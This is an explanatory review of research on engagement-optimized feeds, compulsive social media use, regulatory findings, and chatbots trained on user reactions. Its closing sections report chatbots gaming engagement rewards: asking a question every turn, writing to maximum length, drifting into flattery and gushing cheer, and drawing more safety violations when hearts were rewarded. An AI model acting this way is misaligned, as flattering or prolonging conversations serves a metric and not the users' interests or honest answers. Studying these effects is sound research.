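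The loop is plausible, but the data behind this part are thin. The team captured 961 likes, reposts and replies with value labels from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8 percent) were replies. Nobody tested the loop by changing the weight on replies. A general tilt toward conservative content could also explain the party gap, and more simply. The algorithm most strongly promoted conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, while the values it demoted included caring and dependability. Such a tilt, whatever its cause, would put the feed at odds with Democrats more than Republicans even if nobody replied to anything. A replication found the same gap, though this time the amplified values were slightly in line with Republicans' own, at 0.04.

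Press accounts claimed more than the paper did. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts contradict this. The study also measured values rather than provocation. A post praising tradition can annoy a reader who doesn't share the sentiment, even if it wasn't written to provoke.

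The best support for the reply explanation came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study in a post that 404 Media quotes in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the reply predictor had contributed more than anything else to people seeing ragebait, and that X had known angry replies were the reason. Bier said that in July 2026 X multiplied the predictor's influence by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, and a former executive has reasons to say that a problem is fixed. The admission about the cause is easier to believe because it was not in the company's interest.

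Other work also finds little relation between the order that engagement produces and the order users prefer. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when X users set the values they wanted in their feeds, the resulting order was uncorrelated with X's own. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) could distinguish posts that draw engagement from posts they thought should come first.

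### Does toxicity pay?

If provocative posts hold people's attention, removing them should reduce how much people use a platform. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky, Mateusz Stalinski and a fourth colleague tested this, and one of them summarized the results for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, a browser extension tracked what 742 people did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on their computers. For a randomly chosen part of the group, it also hid toxic posts and comments. The extension counted a text as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least two in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. With this low threshold, exposure to toxicity fell by about as much as the difference between the typical user and someone among the 2 percent who see the least.

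Time on Facebook fell by about 9 percent. The number of ads people saw and clicked on also fell, though not necessarily by as much. An index that combined time, reactions, posts, ad clicks and other measures across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was strongest on Facebook and weakest on YouTube. Some of the lost time went to other social media such as Reddit. Hiding a post also removes any jokes or news it contained, so the missing rudeness may not explain all of the loss, but the mix of topics people saw hardly changed.

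Toxicity does increase engagement, then, at least a little. The experiment also produced evidence on two ways a feed might get worse over time. People who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic ones, which suggests that reading toxic posts makes people's own posts more toxic. However, the platforms' algorithms went on selecting as much toxic material for the treated group as before, even after six weeks without reactions to the hidden posts. This suggests that feeds don't adapt quickly to how each person reacts to hostility.

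Less use doesn't necessarily mean that people missed the toxic posts. In a companion survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want to read more posts like these. The results were mixed, and some toxic posts made people ask for more. Curiosity about a fight in the comments is a real reaction, but it's a poor measure of whether readers are glad they saw the post.

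### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook is the most famous example of a company giving more weight to active reactions. In early 2018 it began ranking its News Feed for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave less weight to passive signals such as clicks and more to shares, comments and emoji reactions. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said that news people shared and talked about would get "some sort of tailwind", while news they only read would get less distribution. Internal documents made public in 2021 show that the formula also boosted posts for "downstream MSI", the reactions and reshares a post would collect as people passed it along.

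Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal described the weights that year in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. According to the same documents, Facebook's data scientists warned that the change was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new algorithm had caused its posts to go from 50 to 80 percent negative. This is a producer's own account of how the ranking changed what it posted, but a party that has become more negative has an obvious interest in blaming Facebook.

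The change may also have handed more influence to people with extreme views. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, model a platform that ranks articles by popularity. Each click adds one point to an article's score. If the reader also endorses the article, by liking or sharing it, the score goes up by a further η points. Readers endorse only articles close to their own view, and the further a reader's view is from the center, the more likely that reader is to endorse anything at all. The authors take this last assumption from studies of who shares political content. In a large population, clicks are then roughly proportional to

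(1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is the supply of articles with political position y and h(y) is the share of readers who would endorse one.

Suppose articles and readers are spread equally widely around the center, and readers click on both sides' articles equally often. (The model has readers favor their own side, which would strengthen the result.) In the simplest version of the model, a reader at the center never endorses anything. A reader one standard deviation from the center endorses 39 percent of the articles they click on that are close to their view, and a reader two standard deviations away endorses 86 percent. Across all readers, 1.5 percent endorse a centrist article, and 8.4 percent endorse an article one standard deviation to the left or right.

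If endorsements carry no extra weight, articles one standard deviation from the center get 61 percent as many clicks as centrist ones, because there are fewer of them. Raising the weight to η = 10 brings this to 97 percent. At η = 100 they get 2.3 times as many clicks as centrist articles, and clicks form two clusters with a gap between them, even though people's opinions and the available articles haven't changed. Total engagement also rises, because keen endorsers find more to endorse. Personalization widens the split further.

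The model treats the center of opinion as the truth, so the farther an article is from the average view, the more it counts as misinformation. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is wrong for many real disputes, though the result about extremes doesn't depend on it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports two controlled experiments that support the model, one on its assumptions about behavior and one on the combined effect of personalization and rewards for engagement.

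Germano and colleagues' evidence from Facebook itself comes from surveys in Italy and the United States. After the 2018 change, people who got their political information online, and from Facebook in particular, became more likely to place themselves at the political extremes and more hostile to the other side, compared with people who didn't. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. That is a strong assumption for 2018, when Italy held a general election in which two populist parties did well and heavy internet users may have responded to events differently from other people. The surveys are therefore consistent with the change having increased polarization, but they aren't enough on their own to establish it.

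### The algorithm or the user's own choices

YouTube is the standard example for the view that people find provocative content without much help from recommendations. For years, critics argued that its recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes", from mainstream videos to extremist ones. Later studies, as Milli and colleagues recount, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through links from other sites or through subscriptions, which are about as clear a request for content as people can make online. The title of one of these studies, by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, describes its typical viewer as already "resentful".

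These studies are evidence against the idea that recommendations commonly turn moderates into extremists. They provide less evidence about whether engagement ranking favors provocative videos among those it recommends. They also can't show what YouTube's earlier algorithms did, because the company was already changing what its algorithm optimized for by 2019.

Users' choices are also hard to separate from the algorithm's effects, because the algorithm influences those choices. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) shows this most clearly. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those in this group who switched to the algorithmic feed began to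 follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts, would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. A researcher who looked at these users a year later would have attributed the difference to their own choices.

Provocative content was only part of what the algorithm promoted in the study. Posts by political activists made up 22 percent of the chronological feed and 27 percent of the algorithmic one. Entertainment gained more, rising from 42 to 52 percent, while news organizations fell from 27 to 11 percent. Conservative posts gained about 20 percent and liberal posts 3 percent. It is unclear whether engagement explains this last difference, because a platform can favor one side for other reasons, including its owner's preferences. However, an earlier study had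 found a tilt to the right on Twitter well before Elon Musk bought it.

### From what people see to what they believe

In 2023 a group of academics working with Meta published experiments on Facebook and Instagram users from the months around the 2020 US election. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, another removed reshared posts, and a third showed people less from like-minded sources. The changes to the feeds were large. Germano and colleagues note that the algorithmic feed showed people more like-minded and less moderate material than the chronological feed and kept them on the platform longer, and that removing reshares reduced time spent on Facebook and clicks on partisan news. Yet none of the three experiments detected an effect on political attitudes or on affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party rather than disagreement with it.

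These experiments are the strongest evidence against the claim that engagement ranking drives people apart, because they were large, randomized and run on the platforms that critics had in mind. Defenders of the claim reply that three months is a short time to undo years of influence. They add that only the participants' feeds changed, so politicians and publishers had as much reason as before to write for the algorithm, and that people who leave an algorithmic feed keep the accounts it led them to follow. All three replies are reasonable, but they could easily be used to dismiss any null result.

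Gauthier and colleagues could test the third reply because some of their participants switched the algorithm on rather than off. Switching it off had no effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta studies. Switching it on moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, participants who switched it on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. These participants had earlier chosen a chronological feed, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the result shows that finding no effect from switching the algorithm off doesn't prove that it never had any influence.

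This does not support the claim about polarization, however. Affective polarization stayed about the same whether X's algorithm was switched on or off, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a slight change. Opinions on particular issues did shift toward the content X was promoting.

Researchers have had more success shifting affective polarization by changing which posts rank high. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-sort the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which Science published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of partisan or antidemocratic hostility,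 such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post with at least four. Before the intervention, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. The extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure by 91 percent, and added more of them for another group.

After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. In short surveys inside the feed, the first group reported about 5 points less anger and the second about 5 points more, again out of 100. In the survey after the experiment, neither group differed significantly from its control group in the emotions they reported. The difference in warmth toward the other party remained, but nobody knows for how long.

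Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, then ran a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both parties' supporters would value, and another added news from reliable outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and their users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

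A degree or two is a small change for six months of different feeds, although the researchers estimate that the gap has grown by only 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones. These experiments also address a narrower question than critics of engagement ranking usually ask. They show that the amount of hostility in a feed affects how people feel about their opponents, but not how much of that hostility engagement ranking had added. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, though both got more than nonpolitical posts. On that evidence, a ranker that maximizes engagement would promote political posts in general, including hostile ones. Milli's audit, however, found that engagement ranking favored angrier tweets among political ones too.

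The results on use are just as mixed. Piccardi's team found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although engagement mostly tended to be lower when people saw less hostility. In Stray's experiment, people with less divisive feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The toxicity experiment found a clear drop in use, but it hid posts outright and used a much lower threshold for toxicity. Provocative content probably does increase platform use, but the amounts are small.

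## Does maximizing time spent produce compulsive use?

Systems that maximize time spent get people to spend more time on them, and people would rather not have spent a substantial part of that time. Different randomized experiments support each claim, so they don't show how much of the unwanted use comes from maximizing time spent.

### Compulsion, addiction and habit

Use is compulsive, in the sense that matters for engagement metrics, if people plan to cut back and fail, or would pay for help cutting back. By this definition, someone who means to stop after ten minutes but regularly stays for forty is a compulsive user, while someone who contentedly watches three hours of videos every evening is not.

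Clinical addiction is a narrower idea. The DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction, a condition in which people persist despite harmful consequences. It doesn't list social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define it. Symptom checklists are a poor substitute because they can count common habits as signs of addiction. In one American sample of 1,933 adults, 84 percent often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction to their phones, but the signs included checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70 percent did. About 42 percent of the sample didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

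A habit, by contrast, means only that using something today makes a person use it more tomorrow. This can be harmless or even useful, as with a routine of practicing a language. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem, which means that people consume more today than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. This is close to the conflict between impulse and considered preference in Kleinberg's model, but Allcott and his co-authors set out to measure it.

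### Measuring unwanted use

In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a total of about two and a half hours a day. The researchers independently randomized two treatments, one to detect habit and the other self-control problems.

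The first treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The difference that remained without payment is evidence of habit.

The second treatment let participants set daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. People can immediately override the limits built into phones, but most participants could not do so with these. The researchers encouraged people to set limits that matched their own ideal use, but did not pay them to do so. Still, 78 percent of the group set limits that actually constrained them and kept them through the final weeks. Someone who is just fond of an app, or used to it, has no reason to want such a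 limit. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting function for three more weeks.

Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results to estimate how much use would disappear in the long run if people had no self-control problems. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The payments of $2.50 an hour had reduced it by 56 minutes, or about 22 minutes for each dollar of the hourly rate, so the limits had the same effect as charging people $1.09 an hour. That amount is an estimate of how strong the temptation is, because a tax of that size would bring use down to what people would have chosen in advance.

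Habit makes the long-run effect larger. According to the model, an extra minute a day in one three-week period directly adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and smaller amounts later, for a total of 0.49. If U is the unwanted use in the long run, it consists of the immediate effect of temptation plus the use that earlier unwanted use has led to:

U = 24.3 + 0.49 × U

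This gives U ≈ 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of the 153 minutes that people spent on the apps.

Only half of those 48 minutes come directly from the measured effect of the limits. The other half comes from the habit calculation, and one result doesn't fit it. If habits fade as people use the apps less, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. The authors suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The main estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely. Most of the 19 alternative calculations in the study give higher figures. The measured effect of 16 percent is therefore a reasonable lower figure for this sample, and the 31 percent estimate depends on the model.

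The sample is a more serious concern. People who volunteer for a study of their screen time may be unusually worried about it, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. Before the study, only 5 percent of participants had used any app to limit their phone use, which seems inconsistent with a widespread desire for limits. People may not have known about such tools or may have found them too easy to evade, but the time they lose may also not be worth much to them. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate, though weighting can't correct for differences that the researchers didn't measure. In an earlier, smaller experiment, Hoong encouraged people to adopt self-control tools and also found signs of substantial self-control problems.

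The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became common on every platform. The same three economists discuss these limits in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). They found similar effects in participants under 30, but had no data on anyone under 18, the group most of the lawsuits and laws are about.

Unwanted use varied widely among participants, so an average can hide a serious problem in a minority. Unwanted use was less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32 percent, and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. These figures imply that about a third of participants accounted for at least half of all unwanted time.

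### Are people better off with less?

The average loss from unwanted use seems modest. Allcott and colleagues put it at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. The loss is small because people gain or lose little from the last minutes of a session, as they showed when they gave up 39 percent of their use for $2.50 an hour. Across all American users, the loss totals about $20 billion a year. Estimates of a single platform's total benefit to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, so a product can be worth having even if people overuse it.

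The effects on well-being are also small. Being paid to use the apps less improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction, and happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The time limits had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

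Deactivation studies, which pay people to leave a platform, have produced similar results. Allcott and colleagues report in the brief that four weeks without Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations in a 2020 study. In a 2025 study, an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05. These studies are good evidence on whether people feel better without a platform, but weaker evidence on compulsion. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranking algorithm, the notifications and contact with friends at once, and any of these could explain the change.

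People can also use a platform more than they would like without lacking self-control. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that social media benefits users if we count only the effects of their own use, but that the total effect is negative once we include the harm to non-users. A teenager whose classmates are all on Instagram may wish it didn't exist and still have good reason to open it. A time limit wouldn't solve this, because it would leave the teenager out of their classmates' conversations.

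### What courts and regulators have found

By late 2026, a jury had found Meta and Google liable for addictive design, and the European Commission had made preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta. The largest case, which American states brought against Meta, settled without a verdict.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in designing their platforms, and awarded $6 million in damages. The case was the first of thousands of pending social media addiction suits to reach trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta then appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). The verdict is a finding of fact about the harm to one young woman, and a jury can find a design negligent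 without determining how much of the harm came from the ranking algorithm rather than the rest of the app.

In their much larger case, the states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. The trial began in Oakland in August. A week later, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The settlement doesn't establish that the accusations are true, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of a worse result. The proposed terms mainly concern the interface. Meta would put a hard cap on young people's daily use, stop sending push notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limit features such as like counts. Plaintiffs in a later case against Meta and Snap made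 similar accusations about endless scrolling, according to CBS News in *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

European regulators have addressed the recommender system more directly. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable measures against them. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had done neither for its addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as features of that design. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also criticized TikTok's time-management tools as too easy to dismiss. The experiment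 with time limits partly supports that criticism, since it reduced use with limits that most people could not immediately override.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its parent company's worldwide turnover. In July the EU preliminarily found that design features of Instagram and Facebook encourage addictive use, according to *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* (Law360).

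The finding most relevant to engagement metrics came on 6 November. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers that such "rabbit holes" can harm mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the alleged breaches concern TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risk. A company can fail in those duties whether or not anyone has measured how much harm its algorithm causes. The Commission's findings were preliminary, and it said in its February announcement that they did not prejudge the outcome.

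### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Chatbots provide a cleaner test of optimizing for engagement, because the interface is little more than a text box and the company can change the replies without changing anything else. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, optimized its bots' replies for engagement in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on what users did after a reply.

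The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, which the company had further trained on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull. The reward model was a smaller language model that learned to predict whether a reply would be engaging. Its training data came from 50 million partial conversations, which the researchers tried labeling in several ways. The simplest counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote anything back, and a stricter version required several more messages. A third counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to generate a new one, and a fourth used the star ratings that the app requested for 5 percent of replies.

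The researchers left the chatbot unchanged. For each turn it wrote several replies, four in the early experiments, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted engagement. In A/B tests, the company measured the average number of messages users sent per conversation, then tested the more successful versions for 30 days on groups of at least 10,000 new users. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 percent. The retention increase is relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users had been active on a given day with the old version, at least 13 would have been active with the new one.

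With a small reward model, the gain in conversation length grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of training examples, reaching 50 percent at 24 million examples. Fourteen percentage points of this gain came from showing the reward model more of the conversation. The researchers saw no sign that the gains had leveled off.

The experiment is strong evidence that optimizing for a reaction can increase use, since the company assigned users at random and kept the interface the same. It doesn't show that the extra use was compulsive. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer are enjoying themselves, and didn't ask whether they had meant to stop earlier. The simplest labeling rule can also conflict with what a user wants. If someone writes that they are going to bed and the bot wishes them good night, the reply counts as a failure because the conversation ends, while a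 reply that starts a new story counts as a success if the user stays up to answer it. Later chatbots trained on approval rather than conversation length had a different problem, flattery.

The length of a conversation and how often a user returns are separate measures, and a long conversation can have many causes. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) studied the complete logs of 2,000 people who had talked to Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that ran from 2016 to 2019 and presented itself as a hip 21-year-old woman. The study recorded exchanges per session separately from sessions per week, and sorted users into seven main motivations with 18 subtypes. Some conversations lasted for hours. Zo also attracted organized groups of trolls who tried to get it to say offensive things. A persistent troll can have a very long session without being lonely, using the bot compulsively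 or even liking it much. The sample was balanced across platforms and levels of activity, so it is better suited to comparing kinds of user than to estimating how common each kind was.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial tested features such as text or voice, the personality of the voice, and the type of conversation, according to their joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*.

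| Comparison | Result | Causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice against neutral voice or text | No worse outcomes | Yes, by random assignment |
| Personal against non-personal conversations | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use at moderate levels of use | Conversation type yes, level of use no |
| Non-personal conversations with heavy use | More emotional dependence | Conversation type yes, level of use no |
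| Brief against prolonged daily use of voice | Better outcomes with brief use, worse with prolonged use | No |
| Longer daily use in general | Worse outcomes | No |

The rows about time are the most relevant to compulsive use, but their evidence is the weakest. Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether long conversations made people lonelier or lonely people sought longer conversations. People who formed attachments easily, or who thought of the chatbot as a friend, also tended to have worse outcomes, as would be expected if heavy users' own traits explained some of the effect. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with people who didn't use it.

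The result for the engaging voice is evidence against the claim that whatever makes a chatbot more appealing makes people more dependent on it. But OpenAI and MIT Media Lab didn't test anything like Chai's reward model, which selected every reply for its expected effect on the user. That is a much stronger form of optimization than designers choosing a fixed voice.

They also ran automated classifiers on nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional engagement was rare. Even among heavy users of voice mode, only a small group had many emotional conversations, and these people were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. As with social media, an effect limited to such a small group might not show up in an average over all users.

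### The metric, the interface and the user

Optimizing for engagement clearly increases the time people spend. Chai's A/B tests showed this for a chatbot, and Twitter's internal tests had shown it for a ranked feed. Neither company measured how much of the added time people would have chosen in advance. Allcott's group measured unwanted time but didn't vary what the apps were optimizing for, so the 31 percent figure doesn't estimate the harm done by engagement metrics. Some of the unwanted time would probably remain on an app that optimized nothing. In the same survey, people said they ate too much unhealthy food and exercised too little, which are problems that ranking algorithms don't cause.

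The interface matters too. The time limits reduced use by 16 percent by making it harder to continue, without changing how any feed was ranked. This shows that adding friction can reduce compulsive use, but it doesn't show that a lack of friction caused all of it. Allcott and colleagues also randomly varied how long people had to wait before extending a limit, from zero to 20 minutes, and are studying whether a short delay is enough for the temptation to pass.

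The metric is hard to separate from the interface because companies use the same metrics to choose both interface features and recommenders. A team that tests autoplay and keeps it because people watch for longer has optimized for watch time, even if the recommender's code hasn't changed. In that sense, the Commission was right to list infinite scroll and the recommender system together. But a recommender can learn what keeps a particular person from leaving, while an interface feature is the same for everyone.

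Self-selection probably explains much of the difference between users. It can't explain the results of the randomized tests, but it could explain most of the link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness. The metric is still a problem even if users self-select. If a minority of people have trouble stopping, a system that rewards minutes will learn disproportionately from them, because they account for so many of the minutes.

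In the policy brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in the future, and addictive if it makes them want to restrict that time. As in Kleinberg's model, a company can't tell the two apart from time spent, but it could by offering firm time limits to both groups in an A/B test of a new ranking formula. If the formula increased both use and the number of people who set limits, at least some of the extra time would be compulsive.

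## What happens when chatbots are trained on their users' reactions?

Chatbots trained on signs of approval become warmer, more cheerful and more agreeable, and people approve of them more. Researchers at MIT, Meta and OpenAI have all seen this. The answers didn't clearly improve in other ways in any of these cases, and at Meta and OpenAI they got worse. It is less clear how much this harms users, because the most serious harm seems to fall on a small minority.

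### Rewarding good moods

Training chatbots on users' reactions predates ChatGPT. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried to improve a chatbot using the way people wrote back to it. They put more than 40 conversational models trained on movie dialogue or Reddit online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They computed rewards from the transcripts. A reply earned more reward if the user's next message had a positive tone, if the user typed more words or kept the conversation going, or if the user laughed, which the program detected by counting "ha"s. Replies also earned reward for resembling what the user had written and for asking a question.

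When the team trained a bot to maximize only the total reward, it asked a question in every turn and always wrote to the maximum length. One of its lines was "where did you say to me?" Learning from old transcripts made this worse, because the bot couldn't try out a strange sentence and see how people reacted. The team trained other versions with a KL penalty, which kept their language close to the starting model's. These wrote plausible English but drifted toward polite, supportive and cheerful talk. One of them answered "what's up?" by telling the user it was "so happy that you're not alone".

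The mathematics of the KL penalty helps explain why it stopped one problem and not the other. When training maximizes R − β × KL, the ideal result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Take an invented case in which β is 0.1. A garbled reply that earns 1 point more than a neutral one has its probability multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the neutral reply. If it started out a billion times rarer than the neutral reply, it is still 45,000 times rarer afterwards. A gushing reply that earns only half a point more gets a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If it started out ten times rarer than the neutral reply, it becomes about 15 times more common. The penalty blocks replies that the starting model almost never wrote, and flattery isn't one of them, because people flatter each other all the time and the model learned from people.

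Ninety paid raters chatted with the bots and scored them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Out of a possible 35 points, the bots that only maximized reward got 11 to 12 and those with the penalty got 14 to 15, so even the better bots scored poorly. Jaques and colleagues also trained separate bots on one reward each, all with the penalty. The bot rewarded for users' positive sentiment did best, with 15.4 points. The bot rewarded for asking questions came second with 14.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The bot that learned from upvotes and downvotes got only 13.0, because users rarely voted.

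The apparent success of implicit feedback in these results comes entirely from comparing reward-trained bots with one another. The comparison with the starting model appears only in a footnote. The trained bots drew more positive reactions than the starting model did, but raters did not rate their quality higher. The paper's explanation is that the rewards covered only part of what makes a good conversation.

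### Meta's heart reactions

Six years later, researchers at Meta tested the idea on a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on heart reactions, which Meta AI users can leave by holding a finger on an answer. About 0.1 percent of answers get one. The researchers treat hearts as implicit feedback, even though users leave them deliberately. This is somewhat justified, because people often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, as they would with a friend, rather than to grade the answer.

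The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, leaving hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but it can't show that pleasing answers brought users back. Someone who enjoys talking to chatbots may leave hearts and return whatever the answers are like.

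The researchers then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85 percent of the time. It was also good at predicting which new versions of the chatbot would get more hearts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes across ten versions that Meta had already tested on users, none of them trained for hearts. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom give refusals a heart.

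The team trained the chatbot, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, using this reward model and two others based on paid annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three chatbots that were otherwise trained identically. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score, again with a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts for each.

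| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent in one version and 28 percent in the other. The larger increase is well supported, with a range of uncertainty from about 19 to 37 percent, but the smaller one could be anywhere from 1 to 19 percent. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

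Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as a drop of up to 16 percent, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Their helpfulness model is a standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer. That rate is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 0.25 means annotators would choose the original chatbot's answer about 56 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52 percent. These figures are rough because the gap varies from prompt to prompt, but they suggest a modest loss with the higher weight and a very small one with the lower.

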